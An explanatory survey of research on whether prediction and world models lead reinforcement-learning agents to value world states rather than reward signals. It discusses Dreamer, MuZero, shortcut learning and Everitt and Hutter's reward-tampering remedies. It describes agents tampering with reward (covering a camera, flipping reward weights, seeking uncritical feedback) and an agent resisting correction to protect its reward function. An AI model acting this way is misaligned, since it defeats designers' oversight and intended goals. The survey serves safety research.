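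The expansion around the goal makes sense for an agent that needs features only to compute value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a single reward of 1 at the goal, moving from two steps away to one step away raises the discounted reward by 0.09, from 0.81 to 0.9. Moving from ten steps away to nine raises it by only 0.04. Squares near the goal differ more in value, so confusing them produces larger value errors. Training on prediction also pushes the encoder to keep distant squares in order.

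Some of the layout in the plots could have come from the images. Fang and Stachenfeld shuffled the images when they compared scores, but the plots come from images in which the agent's position matched its position in the grid. All three agents had the same images, though, and the predicting agent captured the layout best.

Prediction helps only if the target is predictable. In another version of the grid, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's chosen move with one of the other three. The benefit of prediction disappeared as the probability of replacement rose in steps to 0.5.

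Reward also continued to shape the encoder in these agents. In a simulation of an experiment on mice, the agent ran down corridors with vertical or angled stripes, and only the vertical stripes led to reward. After learning, slightly more units in the early layers of the encoder responded to the rewarded stripes. The effect disappeared when Fang and Stachenfeld removed the value network.

They then tested whether the features would serve a new goal. After the agent had learned to reach one square, they froze the encoder, moved the reward to another square and retrained only the value network. All the agents in this test made predictions, but over different horizons. Each one predicted a weighted sum of its future features,

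z₁ + g·z₂ + g²·z₃ + …,

where z₁ is the list of features one step ahead, z₂ the list two steps ahead, and so on. The number g sets the horizon, and they tried values of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. At g = 0 the agent predicts only the next step. At g = 0.8, the features five steps ahead still count for 0.41 as much as those one step ahead.

The agents all learned the first goal quickly, but those with longer horizons learned the second one faster. Any horizon longer than one step seemed to help, and the effect was stronger in larger representations. Fang and Stachenfeld suggest that long-horizon prediction smooths over many steps of experience and so captures the overall shape of the grid. Agents with longer horizons also gave the grid's corners more distinct features, which supports this explanation. Agents that predicted only one step ahead tended to have curved maps that kept neighbours together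 but distorted the overall shape. Every agent in the test used prediction, so the test doesn't show how well an agent without it would have adapted.

Another test kept the reward where it was and scrambled the connections between squares. This time the predicting agents did worse than an agent that only pushed the features of different states apart, because their features had encoded the old grid's layout, which was useful only while that layout stayed the same. They did worse still if they had followed their own policy more closely during the first task, because their features then reflected the transitions that policy produced.

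Good performance on a moved goal is therefore evidence that prediction creates reusable features of the state. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the original agent must have valued the state, but the test can't support that. With the value head again simplified to V = Φw, the agent's values on the two tasks are

V_A = Φw_A and V_B = Φw_B.

Freezing the encoder keeps Φ the same, and retraining replaces w_A with w_B. Success on the second task shows that suitable weights w_B exist and are easy to find. It leaves open what w_A was attached to. (Fang and Stachenfeld's value network has a hidden layer and is not a simple weighted sum, but they retrained it in the same way.)

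The retraining also used the new reward, so the agent's values followed the reward signal, as they would have on either reading. Both before and after the move, the agent received the reward exactly when it stood on the goal square. If the experimenters had instead moved the reward to a square where the agent could press its own reward button, features that described the layout well would have helped it learn to go there too.

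## How credit is divided between features that predict reward equally well

Suppose prediction has given the encoder one feature for the number on the box and another for the number the camera records. The proposal works only if the value head gives more weight to the first. While the two numbers agree, the weight each feature gets depends on how the value head learns and how strongly the features represent each number.

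### A worked example

An invented example, simple enough to solve by hand, shows where the split comes from. Each episode lasts one step, so its value is just its reward. Let s be the world state (the number on the box) and c the signal (the number the camera records). The encoder outputs a·s and b·c, where a and b are the scales of the two features. The value head multiplies them by weights u and v:

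V = u·a·s + v·b·c.

In training, s, c and the reward are always equal, so the value head fits perfectly whenever ua + vb = 1. Call ua its reliance on the state and vb its reliance on the signal. (In the earlier toy case, a and b stood for these two reliances. Here they are scales.)

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. At each step it changes u in proportion to a and v in proportion to b, because s and c are equal and the error is the same for both. The weights therefore stay in the ratio a to b, and learning stops when they reach u = a/(a² + b²) and v = b/(a² + b²). This is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. It gives

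reliance on the state = a²/(a² + b²).

The scale enters twice, because a larger feature gains weight faster and also contributes more per unit of weight.

| Features | a | b | Reliance on the state | Value when s = 0 and c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal scales | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A prediction loss enlarges the state feature | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A prediction loss enlarges both features | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

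The last column is a tampered case, worth 0 on the distal reading and 1 on the proximal reading. In the earlier card example, the agent chose the useful work if its reliance on the state was above 4/7. Here the state feature needs only a modest advantage to pass that threshold, with a about 1.16 times b. But a prediction loss that enlarges both features equally doesn't change the split, and learning to predict a room with a camera in it may well enlarge both.

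If the training data also include one tampered episode, with s = 0, c = 1 and a reward of 1, the value head needs vb = 1 to fit it. The other episodes still require ua + vb = 1, so ua, the value head's reliance on the state, must be 0 whatever the value of a. In this example, prediction acts as a prior over features. It determines which explanation is favored when several fit the data equally well, and evidence can override it.

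The correction can be slow. With a = 3, b = 1 and one tampered episode in every thousand, gradient descent fits the ordinary episodes about 11,000 times faster than it corrects the split. If training stops early, the agent could keep most of its reliance on the state.

The starting weights matter too. If a and b are both 1 but v starts at 0.6, training raises both weights by 0.2, and reliance on the state ends at 0.2 instead of 0.5. The gap between the weights never closes, because no training episode's error depends on it. *LEVI* (2024) describes a similar problem in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network. If the new data don't involve a misleading feature, training leaves the old weight on that feature unchanged.

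The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also affects how credit is divided. Adam, a very common optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier work on linear classifiers found that gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, while Adam tends towards the one whose largest weight is smallest. Applying Adam's tendency to the worked example makes u and v equal, so reliance on the state becomes a/(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 1, that is 0.75, compared with 0.9 under gradient descent.

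### When the encoder keeps learning

The example so far holds the encoder fixed. If the value loss also trains the encoder, it updates each feature in proportion to that feature's weight, as Lyle and Rowland's equations showed. A feature that already has more credit therefore also gets more training.

In the smallest version of the example, this makes no difference. If a and b learn at the same rate as the weights, both contributions to V grow by the same factor, and the split is still a²/(a² + b²), where a and b are now the starting scales. In a deeper network, a small early advantage can grow until one feature gets nearly all the credit. Suppose each quantity passes through three trainable multipliers in a row, which all start at 0.06 for the state and 0.05 for the signal. The state begins with 63% of the output and has about 99% by the time the output fits the reward. If the starting values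 were swapped, the signal would end up with about 99%.

A prediction loss that runs throughout training can preserve the state feature even if the signal gets the credit for predicting reward, because the agent still needs that feature to minimise the loss. The loss would not move the agent's values to the state by itself, but it would make them easier to move later with data in which the state predicts reward better than the signal does.

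The example also assumes that the encoder supplies one clean feature for each quantity, but it is disputed whether real networks do this for a concept such as "diamond".

### Which of two redundant features a network learns

Most of the evidence on real networks comes from supervised learning, where a network never acts and learns to match labels, which take the place of reward.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures of objects that varied in shape, colour and texture. In some training sets, two of these properties always went together (every triangle was red, for example), so either one was enough to predict the label. After training, the researchers froze each network and tested how well linear probes could recover each property from the network's features.

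When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, one was always much easier to recover from the trained network than the other. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. Untrained networks showed the same order, so a network's random starting features gave a good indication of which property would be easier to recover after training. In AlexNet, probes recovered the harder property less well from some layers after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

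These results concern only the representation. To test which feature a network uses, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network 32 binary inputs in another experiment. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one that required combining inputs non-linearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy one did, then made each feature uninformative in turn to see which the network depended on. Even when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one.

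They also trained a network to report both features. Its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. So even when training requires a network to learn a hard fact about the world, an easier fact may dominate its features. A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), reports that the order in which a network learns features also influences its representation. Order could matter for an agent's learned values, because designers can choose whether the agent learns to predict before it receives any reward.

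### Availability and predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two influences on which feature a network uses. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it indicates the correct label. Its availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the worked example, s and c have equal predictivity in training, and a and b set their availability.

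To vary availability and predictiveness separately, the researchers generated artificial data from two hidden quantities. They multiplied each by its own amplification factor and added both into a list of 100 numbers, along random directions. The "core" quantity matched the label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" was at least as available but never more predictive. They trained each network on 3,200 examples, tested it on 900 combinations of the two quantities, and compared its reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

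When both features predicted correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature.

Linear models, however, showed little bias, whereas the linear value head in the worked example is very sensitive to scale. The results differ because the two quantities in the experiment overlapped only partly. Each carried information that the other lacked, so the labels determined a single best set of weights, which a linear model can reach at any scale by giving a small feature a larger weight. In the worked example, s and c are identical throughout training, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and scale determines which one the model learns.

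Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide linear networks are unbiased, but their measure depends on whether a change in availability alters the shape of the learned function. In their linear case only one shape is possible, so the measure is always zero. Rewritten in terms of the original quantities, with equal predictivity, that shape is proportional to

(a²s + b²c)/(a² + b²),

which is the same split as in the worked example.

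The theory predicts a bias in networks with a layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Under several approximations, such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and μ, a number that rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is more than about 1.24 times as available as the other.

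The team found similar effects in images. They coloured a circle and a square to indicate the label and varied their sizes. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger object, even when it was less predictive. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. An agent that learns from images might likewise attach value to whatever fills more of the picture.

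The optimiser changes the size of this effect in deep networks too. Vasudeva and colleagues tested networks on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matched the label, and the much simpler digit matched it 95% of the time. They measured each network's accuracy on the group of test images it classified worst.

| Optimiser | Accuracy after training | Accuracy after retraining only the last layer on balanced data |
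| --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.8% | 71.0% |
| Adam | 14.2% | 84.7% |

Adam made the networks less dependent on the digit, but they still failed on most of the hard images. The jump after retraining shows that their features already contained much of the information about the vehicle and that the last layer had mostly not used it. An agent could have the same problem if its representation contained the world state but its value estimates relied on the signal. Adam doesn't remove the competition between redundant features, since Hermann and Lampinen observed it in image experiments that used Adam.

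### Whether learning to predict changes which feature gets used

These image studies vary the availability of features directly. Supporting the proposal would require evidence that prediction itself makes the right features available enough to get the credit. The closest evidence comes from language models, which learn to predict text before researchers fine-tune them on a task.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned several pre-trained models to recognise grammatical sentences. In most of the training data, the target feature (whether the sentence obeyed a rule of grammar) occurred together with a spurious one, such as the presence of a certain word. They then added examples with the spurious feature alone. They also measured how easy each feature was to extract by counting the bits needed to convey its labels with the help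 of a probe (fewer bits mean easier extraction).

Across 20 pairs of target and spurious features, models needed fewer training examples that separated the two features the easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target was the easier feature, models used it even if no training example separated the two. In a simpler test on number sequences, separating examples that made up 0.1% of the data were enough for an easy target, but even a large share was not enough for a hard one.

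Lovering and colleagues say that they did not establish causation. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) comes closer to doing so because it varies the pretraining itself. It fine-tunes a small model to count a particular symbol, using data that also contains a misleading shortcut. The model avoids the shortcut when the symbol was common enough in pretraining.

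A model can learn to represent a feature long before it tends to use that feature. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then fine-tuned them on 20 ambiguous tasks. In each task, both a grammatical rule and a surface pattern, such as "the" coming before "a", fitted every label. Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rules when nothing else fitted the labels, but strongly favoured the surface patterns when both fitted. Only the published RoBERTa model, with about 30 billion words of pretraining, chose the grammatical rule with some regularity. If agents are similar, a probe could find the world state in an agent's features long before training on prediction helps that feature gain more of the credit for reward.

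*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test with reward in place of labels. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained to continue film reviews. It earned reward for positive text when the prompt contained a target feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

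When the target feature and the spurious feature always appeared together in training, models earned more reward on test prompts with only one of them if the target was easier to extract. On three tasks with progressively harder targets, the features had to be separated in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before models did well on prompts with only the spurious feature. Results were mixed on prompts with only the target feature, which never appeared in training. Cruz and colleagues considered one pair of features at a time and discarded runs in which the model had failed to learn. Both features were properties of the prompt, so the model could not tamper with its reward, and the study doesn't test whether prediction makes an agent value the world over the signal.

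### How much evidence it takes

In the language experiments, separating examples supported the feature that the researchers wanted the model to use. When an agent's reward follows the camera, tampered episodes instead support the unwanted feature, the camera signal. If the same pattern holds, it would probably take more tampered episodes to move the agent's values to the signal when the state is more available relative to the signal.

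Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to think about the amount. They treat supervised learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. For N examples, the cost that differs between models is

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. With little data, L dominates and simple models win. With more data, D matters more and the most predictive model wins, however complex it is.

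While the box and camera agree, D is zero for both readings, so only L matters. Rare tampered episodes increase D for the distal reading, because it sometimes predicts the wrong reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this adds an average of 0.01 bits per episode, and that the proximal reading takes 200 more bits to describe. The proximal reading then becomes the shorter description after 20,000 episodes. World-state prediction can delay this switch by giving the distal reading a fixed advantage, but more data of the same kind will eventually outweigh it.

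Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits with two added clues, a simple but unreliable colour and a complex watermark that was more predictive in the training data. As the theory predicted, networks trained on more data switched from relying on colour to relying on the shape of the digit, but with still more data they could switch to the watermark, which might fail in new conditions. Limiting the data could therefore keep a network relying on a reliable feature.

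These experiments used a fixed source of data, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent influences which episodes it sees. Prediction can continue to determine how credit is divided between the box and the camera only until the agent holds up the card while exploring.

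## World-model agents and objectives computed from the predicted state

An agent with a world model can simulate holding up the card before doing it. The model predicts what the camera would record and what the box would show, and the agent scores the predicted result. Its choice depends on where that score comes from. In many such agents, the score comes from a reward head, the part of the world model that predicts reward. The reward head is trained on the rewards the agent has received.

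### Reward in Dreamer

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn to act mainly by practising inside their own world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3. DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned sequence of easier tasks.

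DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic that estimates value, and an actor that chooses actions. At each step the world model works as follows:

1. It updates a memory, h, from its previous state and the agent's last action.
2. An encoder computes a list of features, z, from h and the new observation.
3. A dynamics predictor guesses z from h alone, without the observation.
4. Three heads read h and z together. A decoder reconstructs the observation, the reward head predicts the reward, and another head predicts whether the episode will continue.

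The loss for the three heads is

L_pred = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z),

where x is the observation, r is the reward the agent received, and c records whether the episode continued. All three terms train the encoder, so both the view of the room and the reward signal shape the state. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, reconstruction forces all the information about the observations to pass through the model's hidden state.

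Two further losses compare z with the dynamics predictor's guess. One moves the guess towards z, and the other, with a tenth of the weight, makes the features easier to predict by moving z towards the guess. Hafner and colleagues switch both losses off whenever the mismatch is below about 1.44 bits, to keep the features from collapsing.

The actor and critic then learn from imagined futures. Starting from a remembered situation, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and the reward head predicts the reward. This continues up to a horizon of 16 steps. In its simplest form, the return that the critic learns to predict is

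r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ²r̂₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·v_T,

where each r̂ is an output of the reward head and v_T is the critic's own estimate at the last imagined step. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so if reward were constant, roughly 95% of the return would lie beyond the imagined steps, and the critic would have to supply it. But the critic's estimates also come largely from predicted rewards in earlier imagined futures. (Hafner and colleagues train the critic on real, remembered rewards too, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined ones.) The actor learns to favour actions with high imagined returns.

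Dreamer therefore pursues the output of the reward head in imagination. This output is a function of the modelled state, but it need not be an objective about the world, because training fits the function to the reward signal. Suppose the reward head gives weight ρ to the number on the box and 1 − ρ to the number the camera records. As with the value head earlier, any ρ fits while the two numbers agree, and the useful work outscores the card only if ρ is above 4/7. The world model moves the problem of dividing credit from the value head to the reward head but doesn't solve it.

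Imagination affects when the agent discovers the card. An agent without a world model generally has to try the card, or something like it, before it can learn what reward it brings. Dreamer's actor can hold up the card many times in imagination, as long as the model has learned from other experience what happens when something blocks a camera. If ρ is below 4/7, the agent can learn to tamper before it receives any tampered reward. If ρ is above 4/7, practice in imagination teaches it to do the work, so it may take much longer to gather the tampered episodes that would lower ρ. It could still try the card by chance, because Dreamer's training keeps some randomness in the actor's choices.

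When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. If someone replaced the reward head after training, the agent would therefore keep its old behaviour until the actor was trained with the new head. Giving the reward head an objective about the world state is not enough to make the agent act on that objective.

### MuZero, with and without extra prediction

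MuZero is a world-model agent that doesn't have to reconstruct anything. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, give its loss as

Σₖ (l_policy + l_value + l_reward),

summed over the steps from 0 to K that the model looks ahead. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is a return estimated from later rewards, and the policy target comes from a search through possible action sequences. MuZero also runs this search when it acts, so its predicted rewards and values influence each choice directly.

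In the card test, the immediate reward is the same whether the box shows 1 or the card is hiding a 0.3. But in the second case, the reward drops to 0.3 if the agent lowers the card, so a model that predicts several steps ahead needs to distinguish the two cases if its training data include what happens when the card is lowered. MuZero can therefore learn a good deal about the world from reward alone, but it only has to learn the facts about the box that help predict what the camera will record.

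Anand and colleagues tested whether MuZero benefits from predicting more than this. They added one of three losses: image reconstruction, latent self-prediction, or a contrastive loss, which trains the model to recognise which later frame could follow from the current one. Their reconstruction loss combines the average error over all pixels with the error of the single worst pixel. A decoder can keep the average low by getting the easy parts of the image right, but the worst-pixel term raises the loss if the decoder ignores a small object.

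Anand and colleagues ran their main test on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames, then tested them on unseen levels, usually with three random seeds. They also built a Q-learning agent that uses the same code, network and replay strategy as MuZero but learns action values without a world model.

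MuZero did better than the Q-learning agent, and self-supervision improved it further. Even without self-supervision, MuZero beat the best earlier methods, which had trained for 200 million frames. In tests with between 10 and unlimited training levels, agents with self-supervision needed fewer levels to perform well.

Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In its hardest test, an agent trains on 45 tasks and then faces tasks with new reward functions. Planning and self-supervision helped during training but helped much less with the new tasks.

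Procgen levels differ in layout and appearance, but the reward function stays largely the same, so the improvement shows that richer prediction can help an agent apply what it has learned to new surroundings. These tests did not put the reward signal in conflict with the world state, so they do not show that the agent values the world state. The Meta-World result suggests that a better world model does not readily help an agent work out what a new task rewards.

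### Any sufficiently general agent has a world model

A designer may not need to add a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must already have one, in the sense that its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works.

Their agent receives a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must also observe the full state.

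The proof recovers the environment's transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. An experimenter could let the agent choose between two goals for 100 presses, one achieved if the door opens at most k times and the other if it opens more often. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice switches when k is near 30, the door probably opens about 30% of the time. The agent's choices reveal this probability even if no part of its network is an explicit world model.

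If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at n = 101 and 0.024 at n = 1,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about some unlikely events.

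Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals in the very next step, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether two actions had success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01.

This theorem weakens the idea that having a world model makes an agent value the world. If the state includes the camera, the agent's goal could be "the box shows 1" or "the camera records 1", and the agent could use the same model to pursue either. A general agent has the model whichever goal it pursues, so something else has to determine the goal.

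### Utility functions over the model

Some designers have tried to specify the goal directly, partly in response to the delusion box, a device that lets an agent control its own observations, including the reward it observes. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the box in 2011 and showed that reinforcement-learning agents will choose to use it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains.

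Hibbard had proposed a solution in 2012, which he called a model-based utility function. The agent uses its world model to predict the state of the environment and computes utility from that prediction. Using the delusion box would change the agent's observations but not the predicted environment, so the agent would gain no extra utility. Hibbard gives himself as an example. He doesn't take up methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that addiction would damage his health and relationships, which he cares about now, and would make him stop caring about them.

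Dreamer also computes its objective from a modelled state, but its reward head learns the function by fitting the reward signal. Hibbard's design protects against tampering because it starts with a function that assigns utility to the environment rather than to the observed reward. Someone therefore has to know how to define the environment's value in terms of the agent's model, which for the magic box means finding the part of the model that represents the number on the box.

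### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to analyse designs like Hibbard's. The diagrams have nodes for the state of the world, the agent's actions and the reward, and arrows that show which nodes affect which. If a path of arrows runs from an action through some quantity to the reward, the agent may have a reason to use the action to change that quantity. If every path from the quantity to the reward runs through one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to change the quantity is to get better information for choosing those actions.

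Their running example is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. At each step the reward is

R = Θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_r × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and not rocks, so Θ_d starts at 1 and Θ_r at −1. But these two numbers are also part of the grid, and the agent can flip the sign of either by standing on its tile. Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks.

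| Plan | Diamonds in goal area | Rocks in goal area | Reward delivered | Score under the original function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bring the diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip Θ_r, then bring everything | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

In the diagram, the path the designers want the agent to use goes from its action to the positions of the diamonds and rocks and then to the reward. Another path goes from the action to Θ and then to the reward. A standard agent that understands the grid will take the second plan in the table.

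Everitt and Hutter's remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. The agent predicts the future states that each plan would lead to, then scores them all with its current reward function. Its action can still change Θ in the future, but the scores depend on the present Θ, which was fixed before the action. This removes the direct path from action to Θ to reward, so the agent brings the diamond.

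Changing the reward function may still matter indirectly. If the agent flips Θ_r now, it will later choose actions that collect rocks, which is bad by its current standards. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its reward function, including from designers who want to correct it. Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that plans as if it would always keep its current function. This agent has no reason to resist correction or to avoid changing its function by accident, so it will walk across the Θ tiles if they are on the shortest route. It may also start something that nobody can stop later, such as a diamond factory, even if it could predict that its user will only want a million diamonds.

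*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) reports an experiment with a similar grid, in which words set the rules and the agent can push the words around. A standard agent quickly learned to change the reward and collect rocks. An agent using the current reward function did not, and it earned less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds.

That agent did not use a world model. It learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and the current rule determined which one it maximised. So the designers had specified which features of the world mattered. The experiment shows that an agent with an objective about diamonds can leave its reward function unchanged, but the agent did not have to infer from its rewards that the objective was diamonds.

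Like a current reward function, a learned reward head scores predicted states, but it can learn to score tampering highly. In the grid, if nobody has ever stepped on the rock tile, Θ_r has always been −1, and two rules fit the reward data equally well: "subtract the number of rocks" and "multiply the number of rocks by Θ_r". The plan to flip Θ_r scores −2 under the first rule and 4 under the second. Once the agent has stepped on the tile a few times, only the second rule fits. Everitt and Hutter argue that, for model-based agents in general, learning how states change is safe in this respect, but an agent that learns to predict the reward signal also learns that tampering increases it.

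Their remedy avoids this by giving the agent access to the reward function itself, so it can compute the reward for any state without visiting it. This is often feasible, because the reward function is usually a computer program. But the program has to accept the agent's representation of the world as input, and the agent has to distinguish the reward function from the part of the world it evaluates. The function also has to be correct. If it rewards something the designers didn't want, the agent will pursue that without tampering.

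### Rewards computed from beliefs

Holding a card in front of a camera changes the input to the reward function but not the function itself. The current reward function would still give the maximum reward for the 1 the camera sees, so scoring the future with it doesn't help. Everitt and Hutter study this with a version of the grid in which the agent and the reward function both receive only the nine squares around the agent as input. The agent can add a fake diamond to this input by visiting a special tile, then walk to the goal area and collect reward for a diamond that isn't there.

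The solution is Hibbard's, which they call model-based rewards. An ordinary planning agent predicts its future observations and adds up the reward for each. An agent with model-based rewards predicts the future states and adds up the reward for those:

observation-based: Σ R(O_k)  model-based: Σ R(S_k).

For the magic box, S includes the number the box shows and O includes the number the camera records. The observation-based sum therefore favours holding up the card, while the model-based sum favours the useful work. In the diagram, observations now lead to reward only through the agent's later actions. The agent has no reason to fake what it sees and good reason to keep its view clear, because accurate information helps it act.

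This design builds the distal reading into the agent, and it needs a correct reward function over the agent's beliefs. Everitt and Hutter list several obstacles to getting one. People may not be able to interpret the agent's internal state, and its meaning may shift as the agent learns. The state probably also describes the camera and any pictures taped to it, perhaps with no clear boundary between these and the rest of the world. The reward function has to depend on beliefs about real diamonds, not fake ones.

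They suggest that people could train such a function by giving feedback while the agent learns, but feedback is another signal the agent can influence. In one of their examples, the agent doesn't know whether its user likes diamonds or rocks. It can ask an expert, who gives the right answer, or a fool, who approves of everything. Suppose again that there are one diamond and three rocks, and that the user is equally likely to like or dislike each kind of object.

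| Whom the agent asks | Expected reward if it takes the answer at face value | Expected benefit to the user if it allows for who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fool | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 |
| The expert | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 2 |

An agent that takes answers at face value asks the fool. An agent that treats answers as evidence about a fixed fact, the user's preferences, learns nothing from the fool and asks the expert. Everitt and Hutter call this uninfluenceable reward modelling. By Bayes' rule, the agent's expected belief after getting the answer equals its belief beforehand,

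E[P(Θ | data)] = P(Θ),

so it can't plan to convince itself of something convenient.

To do this, the agent needs to know how likely each answer is for each possible set of preferences, including when the agent has tampered with the answer. It can't learn this from the data because it never observes the user's preferences directly, so the designers have to supply it. In the box example, they would have to tell the agent that the reward is evidence about the box and that a card in front of the camera makes that evidence worthless. If they could specify this correctly, the agent would no longer need to work out from its rewards which reading was intended.

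### Belief tampering

Everitt and Hutter use the term "belief tampering" for an agent making itself believe something pleasant when its reward depends on its beliefs. They compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let people believe that the world is perfect. They argue that none of the agents in their paper has a reason to do it, because each one judges a plan by what it believes now about the future, not by what it will believe later.

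Suppose an agent can either bring one diamond to the goal area or alter its memory so that it will believe there are a hundred. Its current model predicts one diamond for the first plan and none for the second, so it brings the diamond. Everitt and Hutter explain that, for memory tampering to be attractive, a designer would have to replace the predicted states of the world with predicted states of the agent's mind, and base reward on what the agent would believe in those states.

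Dreamer is closer to that construction than it might appear. Its dynamics predictor learns to predict the encoder's output for the next observation, so an imagined future is a series of predictions about the agent's own internal state, which the reward head scores. Suppose that holding up a card would make the encoder produce the same features as a box that really shows 1. An accurate dynamics predictor would predict those features, and the reward head would give them a high score even if it relied entirely on the feature for the box. Dreamer's memory also tracks past actions, so a well-trained model could still distinguish the two cases, but Everitt and Hutter's argument does not guarantee that it will.

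Everitt and Hutter discuss a more familiar problem, which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported in 2018. An agent trained inside a learned model can find behaviour that earns high predicted reward but fails in the real environment. Everitt and Hutter say this doesn't contradict their claim about belief tampering, because that claim covers the whole system of model and policy. Here, the part that improves the policy treats the model as its environment and exploits the model's mistakes. They expect such failures to be less dangerous than reward tampering because they usually make the agent ineffective, while an agent that tampers with its reward often stays capable.

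### Errors in the world model

Even a perfectly specified objective can lead to the wrong choice if the model is wrong. Hibbard's example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. The card could lead to a similar mistake. Suppose an agent's objective really is the number on the box. The box and the camera have agreed in all its experience, so its model may have learned that the box always shows whatever the camera records. The model would then predict that holding up the card will make the box show 1, so the agent would hold it up.

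*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind of failure. Let T be the way the environment really works and T′ the agent's model of it, and let J be the value of a policy. The reward function is correct and stays the same throughout. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In the card example, π is doing the useful work, which is worth 0.6 both in reality and in the model. π′ is holding up the card, which is worth 0.3 in reality and 1 in the model.

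The main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning some policy and all the policies that result from slightly changing its action probabilities. For such a set, the paper proves that a model is always exploitable unless the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, or all have equal value in one of the two.

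The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its real and modelled values. If some change raises the real value and lowers the modelled one, the model ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. The result also holds if the agent only considers policies that are close to optimal or close to deterministic.

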